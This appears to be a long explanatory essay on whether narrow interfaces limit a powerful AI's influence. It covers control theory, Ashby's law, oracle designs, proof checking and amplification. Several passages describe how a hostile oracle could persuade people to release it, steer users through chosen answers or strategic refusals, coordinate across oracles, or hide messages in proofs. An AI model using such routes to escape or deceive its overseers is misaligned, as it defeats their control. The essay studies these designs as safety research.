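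### Four settings for sixteen temperatures

Suppose the tank's temperature is equally likely to be at any of 16 levels, and the four valve settings lower it by 0, 4, 8 or 12 levels. Using the same setting regardless of the temperature removes no uncertainty, because it lowers all 16 possible temperatures by the same amount. The controller reads ten bits, but its choice among four settings can carry at most 2 bits of information about the temperature, so it can remove at most 2 of the 4 bits of uncertainty. It reaches this limit if it lowers the hottest four levels by 12, the next four by 8 and the next four by 4, which always leaves the temperature among the lowest four levels. Better sensors wouldn't help, because the controller would need 16 settings to reach a single level every time.

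The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had already found a limit like this by counting. A regulator tries to cancel disturbances, and if it responds in the same way to two different disturbances, two different outcomes result. As Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it,

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) the variety of responses, V(E) the variety of outcomes that remains, and K the variety that the system absorbs by itself. Measured in bits, the tank has V(D) = 4, V(R) = 2 and K = 0, so at least 2 bits of variety remain, as before.

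The tank's own dynamics can also reduce uncertainty about the temperature. Suppose that fully opening the valve always brings the temperature to level 0, wherever it started. An open-loop controller can then remove all 4 bits of uncertainty by leaving the valve open, and neither limit rules anything out. A controller can therefore steer its surroundings very reliably without using any information, and an inspector who sees only the steady temperature can't conclude that the controller is observing anything.

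In other systems, uncertainty about the state grows when no controller intervenes. Touchette and Lloyd simulated one such system, the logistic map, in which a number x between 0 and 1 becomes r × x × (1 − x) at each step. With r = 3.7825, a small uncertainty about x grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step, which adds 0.59 bits of entropy. No open-loop controller, which acts without measuring x, can hold x in place. A feedback controller can do so by adjusting r slightly whenever x is near the target, but if its sensor reads x to within 0.001, it can't confine x to a range narrower than about 0.0015. In simulations of around 10,000 trajectories, the controller came close to this limit when the sensor rounded its readings, and did noticeably worse when random noise disturbed them. If the controller's action carries less than 0.59 bits about x at each step, the controller will lose control of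 x, so designers can't make the interface arbitrarily narrow.

For ΔH_open, Touchette and Lloyd take the maximum over all possible starting distributions, including ones very unlike the actual one. For example, suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four slots above a tray. Lever A drops the ball into the tray if it is in slot 1 or 2, and lever B does so if it is in slot 3 or 4. Pulling lever A blindly removes half a bit of uncertainty. Someone who knows which pair of slots holds the ball has one bit of information and can always drop the ball into the tray, which removes all 2 bits.

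So one bit of observation gains a bit and a half over the best blind action from this starting point. This is consistent with the theorem because a more favourable start determines ΔH_open. If the ball were known to be in slot 1 or 2, pulling lever A blindly would remove a full bit. The limit is therefore 1 + 1 = 2 bits, which the observer exactly reaches. The theorem is easy to misremember as saying that an observed bit never gains more than one bit over the best blind action from the same starting point, which is false.

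### A password for a million bits

In the LessWrong post *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?*, John Wentworth conjectured that observing N additional bits lets a system perform at most N additional bits of optimization. Optimization can be measured by giving the system a random goal, letting it act, and calculating how much the outcome alone reveals about the goal.

The lamp example fits the conjecture. If the goal is equally likely to be "on" or "off", a person in another room can't make the lamp match it, so the outcome carries no information about the goal. A person who can see the lamp can make it match every time, and the outcome then carries one bit of information about the goal.

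Wentworth then refuted the conjecture with a counterexample that uses a password. A sender submits a message together with a guess at a random password. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and all zeros otherwise. With a ten-bit message and a one-bit password, a sender who has to guess is right half the time and conveys about 5 bits on average. A sender who knows the password conveys about 10, so observing one bit lets the sender convey about 5 more.

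Wentworth's own figures are more dramatic. With a 50-bit password and a message of a million bits, a guessing sender conveys on average

2^−50 × 1,000,000 ≈ 2^−30

bits, or about a billionth of a bit. A sender who knows the password conveys about a million. Each bit added to the password halves the chance of guessing it, so each bit observed doubles what the sender can convey. Since the message can be as long as one likes, an observed bit has no fixed maximum value.

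Most of the password's effect comes from the way its surroundings are set up, since somebody had to build a channel for a million bits before the password was useful. This may seem like cheating, but the real world contains many such arrangements, including bank accounts and safes.

The example is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's limit, because the limit applies to entropy reduction: 50 bits of observation can add at most 50 bits of it. A sender who has to guess the password will almost certainly produce a million zeros, so the outcome has almost no entropy left to remove. A sender who knows the password and always submits the same message also produces a predictable outcome, so the two do about equally well in terms of entropy. Unlike entropy reduction, Wentworth's measure also reflects that the password lets the sender choose which outcome will be certain.

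Changing the rules slightly makes the conflict look worse. Suppose the channel ends in a store of a million random bits, which a correct guess replaces with the message and a wrong guess leaves alone. A blind guess now removes about a billionth of a bit of entropy, while a sender who knows the password removes a million bits. This is a larger version of the ball and levers example. ΔH_open is the most entropy a blind sender could remove from any starting distribution, including one in which the password is certain to be the one the sender always tries. In that case a blind sender would also remove a million bits, so the theorem's limit is 1,000,050 bits. That limit is correct but nearly useless here, and an inspector who assumed that each bit of information lets a sender remove at most one more bit of entropy would be badly wrong about this lock.

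### Small outputs that unlock large ones

The password's sender has an enormous output space, with 2^1,000,050 possible submissions. When the output space is small, Wentworth's measure can't exceed the number of bits in the output, however much the system observes. The valve controller's goal, for example, can affect the outcome only through the choice of one of four settings. For someone who knows everything the controller observed, the outcome can therefore reveal at most 2 bits about the goal. This is a real advantage of a small output space, because in any given situation the controller can't select among more than four courses of events, however intelligent it is.

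But a small output can help someone else use a large one. A system with a 50-bit output could give the password to a person who then sends the million bits. Two results about communication networks show how much a short hint can help.

*On the Power of Cooperation* (2014) describes two senders who share a channel without knowing each other's messages. Each sends one of 2^m symbols. Most pairs of symbols are lost, but the rest arrive intact. A helper who sees both messages can give the senders a short hint. One sender assigns each message a block of symbols, any of which can convey that message, and the hint identifies one that won't clash with the other sender's symbol. For large m, a hint slightly longer than log2(m) bits raises the total capacity by about 0.76m bits. If an m of one million is large enough for the theorem to apply, a 24-bit hint adds roughly 760,000 bits per use of the channel.

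A hint from a helper who has seen both messages helps far more than a hint of the same length from a sender who has seen only one message. If the two senders exchange hints directly, they gain at most the number of bits they exchange.

Langberg and Effros (2016) prove in *On the Capacity Advantage of a Single Bit* that one bit, sent only once, can increase how much a network can carry. One sender in their network uses the letters a, b, A and B, and the other uses 0 and 1. The receiver can't tell a from b when the other sender's symbol is 0, or A from B when it is 1. A helper sees both messages in advance and uses one bit to tell the first sender whether to swap capitals and small letters throughout its message. Swapping makes the ambiguous letters clear and the clear ones ambiguous, so if 900 letters out of 1,000 would have been ambiguous, only 100 are after the swap.

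With this bit and a fixed number of others that go to the receiver, the senders can reach rates of 1.24 and 1 bits per use. Without these bits, they cannot reach even 1.19 and 0.97. Langberg and Effros then consider adding the one-time bits one at a time. Since all of them together enlarge the capacity, at least one must enlarge it when it is added. Their result applies when every message has to get through reliably, and they leave open whether it holds when only the average error matters.

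These networks are artificial, and the helper is not a dangerous AI. But like a capable AI behind a bounded interface, it has a narrow output and a lot of information about the situation. The number of bits it sends is a poor guide to how much effect they have.

### Choice, information and stakes

People who say that a narrow interface limits a system's influence may mean that it limits how many outcomes the system can choose among, how much information it uses, or how much depends on its choice. A system that controls a tank's valve with four settings has at most 2 bits of choice at each step, and at most 2 bits of information about the tank can affect each action, but the number of settings doesn't limit how much depends on the choice.

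Suppose a gas detector at a chemical plant outputs either "quiet" or "alarm" once a second, the smallest choice a useful detector could have. The alarm shuts down the plant, floods the reactor with water and starts the evacuation of a town of 20,000 people. If it sounds on average in one second out of ten million, or about three times a year, the entropy of the output is only 2.5 millionths of a bit per second, or about 78 bits a year. Even with so little output, a false alarm might cost millions and a missed one might kill people.

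The system's output carries little information on average, partly because the stakes are high. Nobody wants evacuations to be routine, so evacuation signals are rare, and rare outputs add little to the average. An inspector who looked only at the information rate would therefore overlook the evacuation signal, the output that matters most.

One way to define the stakes is by expected losses. Let L(s, a) be the expected loss if the system gives output a while its surroundings are in state s. The stakes in that state are

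max_a L(s, a) − min_a L(s, a)

the difference between the worst output and the best. If closing the valve on a very hot tank would cause $20 million of damage and opening it fully would cause none, the stakes are $20 million. The formula needs at least two outputs, but beyond that their number puts no limit on the result. If somebody connected the same valve controller to a model tank in a classroom, its table would stay the same and the stakes would almost disappear.

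Entropy doesn't capture this either. A controller that bursts the tank every time leaves no more uncertainty about the outcome than one that always keeps it cool. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy, and that an engineer may want to minimise something else, such as distance to a target or energy use.

How dangerous an output is can also depend on when the system gives it. At the English chemical reactor, leaving both controls unchanged was dangerous only for a short time after the catalyst was added.

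A complete list of a system's answers is therefore only half of what an inspector needs. The other half is how the surroundings respond to each answer in each state they might be in. For the valve, this is quite manageable. With the earlier model of the tank, which had 4,096 states, four settings give 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 responses to check. If all of them are acceptable, then no controller can do harm in that model by way of the valve, whichever of the 3 × 10^616 tables it follows and whether or not a planner produced it. The inspector wouldn't even have to look at the controller. (Following the responses from state to state extends this to repeated settings.)

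This seems to be the strongest safety argument for a small output space. It holds even if the system is an agent, because someone can review every possible output in advance, which nobody could do for a system that writes essays.

Most real tanks would fail such a check, because closing the valve on a hot tank is unsafe in almost any design. The owner can then verify that the controller never does this, or make the mistake less harmful, for example by fitting a mechanical relief valve that opens by itself at high pressure. The relief valve reduces the harm any controller could cause, including one installed years later without the inspector's knowledge.

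The check is also only as accurate as the model of the surroundings. A few thousand states can describe a tank fairly well. When the output goes to a person, as with a question-answering system that gives short answers, what happens next depends on what that person decides to do, and the possible decisions are much harder to list.

### Channels that nobody declared

All these limits cover only the inputs and outputs that the designers declared. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered how to stop a program from passing information to any program except its caller. Lampson began by requiring the confined program to be memoryless, since otherwise it could keep data from one call to the next. But a memoryless program can still leak information through effects on its surroundings that nobody intended for communication. Lampson thought it unlikely that any rigorous method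 could find every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

The valve planner's response time was a channel of this kind, and it raised the limit on choice from 2 bits to 5.

Where blocking such channels would take too many resources, Lampson suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage might settle for limiting the channels' capacity. This is sensible for protecting a large file, because a few leaked bits usually reveal little of it. It protects less against steering, because a single undeclared bit could set off the alarm. An inspector who finds a small leak therefore also has to find out what might respond to it.

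## Powerful systems restricted to narrow questions and answers

Some safety proposals assume that the system is a capable and possibly hostile agent. They restrict what it can read, what it can output or what earns it a reward, so that nobody has to prove it contains no planner. Most of them concern *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions, and all of them give up some usefulness for safety.

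### Choosing from a short list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gives whatever output earns it the most reward. It also assumes that escaping would earn the oracle the highest reward, and that at least one possible output, perhaps an extremely persuasive message, would lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle allowed to write anything will give an output that gets it released.

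Their low-bandwidth oracle can't, because it has to choose from a list of answers that people have prepared. Suppose the list names 100 companies, and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. The oracle picks one, and its users act on the answer. After a week they rank all 100 by how they actually did, and pay the oracle a reward of

R = (100 − rank) / 99

which is 1 for the best share and 0 for the worst. Then the episode ends, and nothing that happens later affects the reward. If people want more varied answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow every message shorter than that.

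The list of answers has to be safe given what people will do with each one, since even a single "yes" can set off an evacuation. An answer can also make itself true, as a forecast of a bank failure can. Suppose an oracle is rewarded for correctly predicting which of two companies' shares will rise more. Without a prediction, Acme's would rise 5% and Bolt's 4%, but investors push up whichever company the oracle names by another two percentage points. Acme would then win by 7% to 4% if named, and Bolt by 6% to 5%. Both answers earn the full reward, so the oracle can choose which company benefits. If the push is only half a point, Bolt would reach 4.5% and lose, so only "Acme" earns the full reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke call questions of this safer kind "top answer preserving".

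A short answer can still draw on a lot of knowledge. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking an oracle which of many research projects to fund, then funding its choice along with another project picked at random. The oracle's reward depends on how much better its project turns out than the random one, and the judges may decide for themselves what counts as better.

### Twenty questions

A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, but people rarely stop at one question. Suppose an engineer has a numbered list of a million tank designs and asks an AI oracle whether the best one is in the first half. Each answer halves the list, so 20 answers are enough to single out one design (2^20 = 1,048,576). If exactly one design has a flaw that nobody would notice before building it, an engineer choosing at random would pick it one time in a million, but a hostile oracle could lead the engineer to it every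 time. At about 4.7 bits per letter, about 470 yes-or-no answers can spell out any 100-letter message.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's defence is to use an episodic reward. An oracle that cares only about the reward for its current answer has no reason to make that answer worse to help build a message that will be complete 19 questions later. But this works only if people can score each answer before they ask the next question, and nobody can score "the best design is in the first half" without knowing which design is best.

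They discuss the same problem with two oracles, each limited to 5 bits, that together answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. Suppose one of 1,024 sections of pipe is leaking. The first oracle names one of 32 stretches of pipe, and the engineer tests that stretch, rewards the oracle and shuts it down. The second oracle then names a section within that stretch. This arrangement is safe because the first oracle is no longer waiting for a reward when the second one answers. If the engineer can test only a complete ten-bit answer, both oracles are waiting for their rewards at the same time, and each can supply half of a dangerous message. People would then need to check the 1,024 combinations as well as the 32 possible answers from each oracle.

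The low-bandwidth oracle is still an agent under the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, because it would choose the persuasive message if someone added it to the list. The restriction limits what the oracle can achieve, but it protects people only while the list and the boundaries between episodes stay the same.

Safety also depends on whether the oracle's goals are limited to the present episode. People can write the reward rule, but a trained system might have learned to pursue a different goal. In an imagined dialogue in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Alice suggests asking an AI which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI, and assumes that it can't coordinate with future AIs. Bob replies that it can, so its answers might steer the world towards a hostile AI.

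### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, may give answers of any length, but it removes the reward for influencing people. Suppose the question is how much profit a company will make next year. A random device erases the oracle's forecast with a probability of, say, 1%. If the forecast is erased, nobody ever reads it, and an automated system waits for the actual profit and rewards the oracle according to how close the forecast was. In the other 99% of cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read the forecast.

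Under these rules, the oracle gains nothing by writing a persuasive message, because people read the message only after the oracle's reward has been set to zero. The oracle does best by accurately forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its forecast.

The scoring rule has to encourage honest forecasts. Squared error does, because the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is always the expected profit. For example, if the profit is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a forecast of 5 has an expected squared error of 25, and a forecast of 10 has one of 50.

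Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on 26 fictional companies. Unread forecasts had no effect on profits. When a forecast was public, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for public ones.

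An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts could have raised this company's profit from 6 to 10.5 by predicting 10.5, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to do this because the state of the actual world doesn't influence its reward, as *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains.

The system's forecasts can turn out wrong when people react to them, but for warnings, this is what people want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes to use the predictions to keep them from coming true. A forecast that a flood will drown 40 people if nobody hears a warning is useful because the town can then evacuate.

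The design has other drawbacks. The automated scorer must be impossible to manipulate, and it can score only what somebody measures. For example, "Will this treatment work?" is a useful question only if doctors test the treatment after the answer is erased. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question and reading its answer, because the first oracle might predict this and include the second one's influence in its forecast. And if 1% of answers are erased, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so users never lose an answer.

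### Problems in disguise

*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* proposes restricting what the system can know about its task. It argues that a system can serve its own aims through its answers only if it has slack, meaning more than one acceptable answer. For example, a system asked for a list-sorting program and a proof that it sorts correctly could return one that also starts a nuclear war. The safest questions have a single right answer that is easy to check, such as the prime factors of a number. For questions with several right answers, the paper proposes hiding from the system what the answer is for.

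The example in the post is matching two graphs. A graph is a set of points joined by links, and the task is to pair the points of one graph with those of another so that all the links correspond. Before the system sees the graphs, the user renames all the points at random. Here both graphs are a triangle with a tail:

| | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| Original links | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 | A–B, B–C, B–D, C–D |
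| Random renaming | 1→3, 2→1, 3→4, 4→2 | A→C, B→A, C→D, D→B |
| Links the system sees | 1–3, 3–4, 1–4, 2–4 | A–C, A–D, A–B, B–D |

The system pairs 1 with B, 2 with C, 3 with D and 4 with A. The user then reverses the renaming. Original point 1 was renamed 3, the system paired 3 with D, and D was originally C, so 1 belongs with C. In the same way, 2 belongs with D, 3 with B and 4 with A.

Swapping the partners of 1 and 2 gives a second right answer. The system can choose between two pairings of the renamed points, but it can't determine which original pairing the user will get from each.

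The disguise is stronger here than the post suggests. When two graphs have the same shape, the right answers differ only by a symmetry of the graph, such as swapping points 1 and 2. Even a system that knew both original graphs could work out the renaming only up to such a symmetry. So whichever right answer it gives, the user ends up with a right answer chosen uniformly at random. The system's only remaining influence is whether it answers.

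The problem is also less useful than the post suggests. The author treats it as NP-complete, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions could be translated into it. Nobody has shown that matching two whole graphs is NP-complete, and ordinary programs can often do it quickly. Finding a copy of one graph inside a larger one is NP-complete, and the user can rename the points in the same way, but the larger graph may contain several copies that differ by more than a symmetry. In a road network, for example, one copy might be in the north and another in the south. Renaming a junction doesn't change how many roads meet there, so a system that recognised the network from its pattern of junctions could choose between the copies.

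The author describes a failure of this kind. Many of the questions happen to include the whole of Wikipedia, translated into links between points. The system decodes it and finds an article about itself that mentions a common test problem. When it next receives that problem, it works out how it was renamed and, from the correct answers, gives the one that will start a nuclear war. The author has no idea how likely this is. A reader objects that disguising the questions is rather pointless if the system knows enough about the world to predict the original question.

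*On Hiding Information from an Oracle* examines when a person can get an answer from a more powerful solver without revealing the question. Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian proved that for NP-hard problems, which include all the NP-complete ones, the questioner has to reveal more than the question's size unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) describes this result. A perfect disguise therefore seems impossible for the problems where the system would be most useful. A partial disguise might be good enough, but somebody would have to show that the system can't see through it.

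### One bit about a proof

*Relevant limited AI*, by Yudkowsky and alexei, describes an even more restricted oracle. A person enters a mathematical statement, and the oracle, inside a shielded box, writes a proof in a formal logic. A simple verifier, whose exact code the oracle doesn't know, checks the proof in a sandbox. It outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, then discards the proof. Nobody reads anything the oracle has written, so it has no chance to persuade anyone.

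If the verifier has no bugs, a 1 is trustworthy even if the oracle is hostile, because the oracle can't get a 1 without a valid proof. A 0 is much less informative, since the oracle may have failed to find a proof or only pretended to fail. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* describes a similar oracle that may prove a statement, disprove it or give up, and its owners shut it down if it gives up more than 1% of the time. Over 10,000 questions, it may therefore give up 100 times, and it can choose which 100 in about 2^800 ways, which is enough to send a hidden message of about 170 letters if anyone outside knows how to read it.

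The main objection is that such an oracle may be too limited to matter. Yudkowsky and alexei write that nobody has proposed a way to save the world by learning which theorems are provable. Humanity also cannot agree to build only this kind of AI, so others would go on building less restricted systems. In the Arbital dialogue, Bob accepts that the arrangement might be safe but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable and says the oracle could advance mathematics more than people could in two hundred years. Bob replies that it would speed up his own field, the theory of safe AI, by perhaps a month, because most of the work is in thinking up the theorems. If the oracle also suggested theorems, its output would again give it many ways to influence people.

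However, a comment on the Arbital page points out that people can recover a whole solution from one-bit answers by asking whether one exists that starts with 1, or with 0, and so on. Suppose the engineer with a million tank designs has an exact specification that at least one of them meets. The engineer asks the oracle to prove or disprove that some design from 1 to 500,000 meets the specification, then halves the remaining range and asks again. After twenty proved answers, the engineer has found the lowest-numbered design that meets it.

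Both oracles give the engineer 20 bits, but the one that gives opinions can steer the engineer to any of the million designs. The proof oracle can't steer the engineer through its answers, because each question has only one answer it can prove. It can still refuse to answer, so the engineer must not treat a refusal as a "no", which would let the oracle steer by refusing. The number of bits the system outputs therefore matters less than whether the verifier would have accepted different ones.

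Progress in 2026 makes the charge of uselessness look partly out of date. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, describes OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a later blog post by Fortnow, asks what people could do with an efficient method for every problem with easily checked solutions that they can't already do by other means, apart from breaking codes. (The post also mentions an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though Fortnow expects it never to beat existing solvers in practice. One of Froese and colleagues' lower bounds on the time needed to verify networks assumed this hypothesis and so loses its support. Their W-hardness and NP-hardness results don't depend on it.)

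So a system that only proves theorems could be extremely valuable to science. But the objection was mainly about preventing a catastrophe caused by other AI systems, and these results do little to answer it. Mathematicians also get much of the value from the proofs themselves, which the proof oracle's verifier would destroy.

### Large outputs and small checkers

If the verifier is reliable, people may not need to discard the proof. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the best example so far, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

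*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checker confirms that each step is an accepted axiom or follows from earlier steps by a permitted rule. It doesn't need information about how anyone found the proof or why it works.

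*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records checks of the exported proof, which takes up 61.6 gigabytes. A checker called con-leche accepted all of it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and another, nanoda, took 28 minutes. The statement it proves takes up only two lines. It is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of 1/2.

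There are roughly 2^(5 × 10^11) possible files of this size, but the checkers had to examine only the one Alpöge released. Verification therefore does not require a small output space if the specification is exact and the output includes evidence that a simple program can check. But this guarantee is narrower than the one from enumeration, because it covers only the proof that was checked, and each new proof must be checked too.

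A reader of *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* asks how anyone can be sure that a clever system hasn't found a way to fool the checker. The worry is serious, because Lean had a soundness bug earlier in 2026, the kind of flaw that can let a checker accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), therefore relied on several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them. The communities certified the proof within about a day of its release.

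A checker can't verify that the formal statement is the one people meant. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, namely that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean these numbers include zero, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

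Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check, because experts had already vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

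A proof's validity is also no evidence of its producer's aims, since a hostile planner's proof can be just as valid as an honest mathematician's. This is a large part of the method's appeal. But every theorem has many valid proofs, and a checker will accept any of them, so a system can hide a message in its choice of proof. If it could choose between two equivalent wordings on one line in every thousand, 17 million lines could hide 17,000 bits, or about 3,600 letters. Discarding the proof would close this channel, but then mathematicians couldn't learn from it.

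The danger is greater when people run the output instead of just checking it. The program that sorts lists and also starts a war could come with a valid proof that it sorts lists. A specification that excluded this program would also have to cover what it may do to the rest of the computer and anything connected to it, which is much harder to write down than the rule for a sorted list.

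## Agents built from parts with small inputs and outputs

The oracle proposals restrict one powerful system. Another approach gets powerful results from many weak parts, each with an interface so small that people can check it completely.

Column addition uses a small table to add large numbers. The table adds two digits and a carry, so it has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 rows, which an inspector could check in half an hour. Someone who applies it to one column after another can add two 1,000-digit numbers. There are about 10^2000 possible pairs of such numbers, but the inspector doesn't have to check them, because a short proof shows that if every column is right, the sum is right.

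A table that controls a memory can do far more than add. In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine that reads one symbol at a time from an endless tape and looks up in a finite table what to write and which way to move. A single table of this kind can carry out any computation that a computer can, if the right program is on the tape. That program could be a planner with a model of the world and a goal. The whole machine would then have agent structure, but checking every row of the table would not reveal it, because the planner is on the tape.

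### Large questions in small pieces

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building a capable AI from many copies of one overseer. The overseer could be a person or a model trained to imitate a person. The copies split a large question into smaller ones and combine the answers. Christiano worried about "attacks", messages that make a cooperative overseer stop cooperating, such as an argument for sabotaging the work. Such an argument could convince every copy that reads it, so adding copies doesn't protect against it. Extra copies do help with random lapses, because if each copy goes wrong on one day in a million, a large group will rarely contain more than one bad copy at a time.

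Christiano's remedy is to split questions until each piece is too simple to contain an attack. To define "simple", he imagines picking questions at random by any method that isn't deliberately harmful. Half the time, the method picks a question and then takes one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

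With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up one time in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits.

Splitting helps only if the subquestions are simpler than the original. Suppose that answering any question takes N subquestions. The same subquestion can come from many different questions. For example, "When did the bank fail?" could help to establish whether the failure caused a recession or whether a new law caused the failure. If Q′ is the subquestion and Q_1, Q_2 and so on are the questions that lead to it, then

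µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Q_i) / 2N

because the method picks a subquestion half the time and chooses among N of them. So Q′ is simpler than any Q_i that makes up no more than 1/(2N) of the sum. With 16 subquestions, this limit is 1/32. Someone who sees only the subquestion must therefore have no better than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. Since 32 = 2^5, each subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original. Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity wasn't the right one, and hoped for something better.

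Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10^8 questions would contain no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. He didn't know where in between attacks would begin. These figures are his judgement, and no experiment supports them, but he did estimate how long an experiment would take. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that people looking for attacks on purpose would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. On that guess, ten people could do the equivalent of testing 100 million random questions in three weeks to five years.

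Such a search would still be a test, because a clever attacker might find a question that nobody had tried. Verification would mean trying all 10^8 questions, which would take 500 people a year at the same speed. That would be expensive but possible, unlike trying 10^30 questions, and it would leave no untried questions for an attacker to find.

### A table in place of the overseer

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's work might have in mind. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as possible. A low-bandwidth overseer may respond only to inputs from a small finite set, and passes on other information without reading it. This restriction applies to both the original question and the answers from other copies.

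An overseer can work on information without reading it. Suppose it has to find the larger of two thousand-digit numbers. It sees only "compare [A] and [B]", where [A] and [B] stand for the numbers but hide their digits. It asks other copies of itself for the first digit of each number. If the digits differ, the number with the larger first digit is larger, and the task is done. If they are the same, the overseer asks another copy to compare the remaining digits, which are hidden in the same way. No copy sees more than two digits.

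Saunders points out that if there are few possible inputs, people can record the overseer's response to each one and replace the overseer with a lookup table. So if you doubt that such a table could do some task, however many times it was used, you should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. Christiano similarly described the proposal as implying that, if the restricted overseers can solve arbitrarily hard problems together, a giant table of human answers to simple questions is a sort of core for reasoning, and using it enough times could produce behaviour of any sophistication. Whether such a core exists and is small enough to check is an open question.

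Saunders also translates Christiano's two numbers into more familiar units:

| What the overseer can see at once | 10^8 possible inputs | 10^30 possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The last row seems to overstate the number of words. It implies about 2.6 bits of information per word, but English is usually thought to carry around one bit per letter, which would reduce the figure to about 5 to 20 words. By either estimate, an overseer in the range that Christiano considered safe can't read a paragraph as long as this one.

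This restriction makes the group worse at some tasks, such as translation. A good translator relies on a feel for whole sentences that nobody can write down as rules. If no copy may see more than a few words, translations get worse, and the group may be reduced to advice such as looking the words up in a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss and hoped that the group could learn to use outside experts safely, including human translators. Saunders concludes that such an AI wouldn't really learn to reason from humans. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason in small steps, which includes some hard philosophy, and the AI would then learn those steps.

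Christiano had a little evidence that small steps can be enough for images. He had played three informal rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One debater might say it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend that claim by saying two lines meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. Saunders, however, ended up more nervous about whether the whole approach would work.

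### A group with a goal that no member has

Christiano also warned that a group can behave badly even if every member is helpful and honest. Suppose someone asks the group what to do with a chemical tank. One copy splits this into "What does the user want?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" Another answers the first question with "as much product as possible", which is roughly true but omits the workers' safety. Other copies then predict how much product each valve setting would yield, and one of them picks the setting with the highest predicted yield.

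Although no copy has done anything wrong, the group now has a representation of values, a model of the tank and a procedure for choosing the best plan, which are the three parts of Altair's agent structure. The group is optimising for an incomplete description of what the user wants. If a table has replaced the overseer, each of these steps is a row in the table, and an inspector could approve every row, including the sensible-looking one that splits the original question in two.

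Christiano also mentioned the danger that some patterns of messages might spread through the group because they are good at spreading, and come to pursue ends of their own. He thought more rounds of the same safety techniques would probably deal with this. Solving the problem with "What does the user want?" seemed to him to require people who understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and nobody understands that yet. Nor does anyone have a proof that connects the parts of a group of overseers to the whole, as there is for column addition.

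### One token at a time

Language models already work in small steps. They write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, somebody could read the whole list in 28 hours at one token a second, and would probably find nothing dangerous in it. But in 1,000 steps the model can write any of

100,000^1,000 = 10^5000

texts, which include working computer programs and fraudulent emails.

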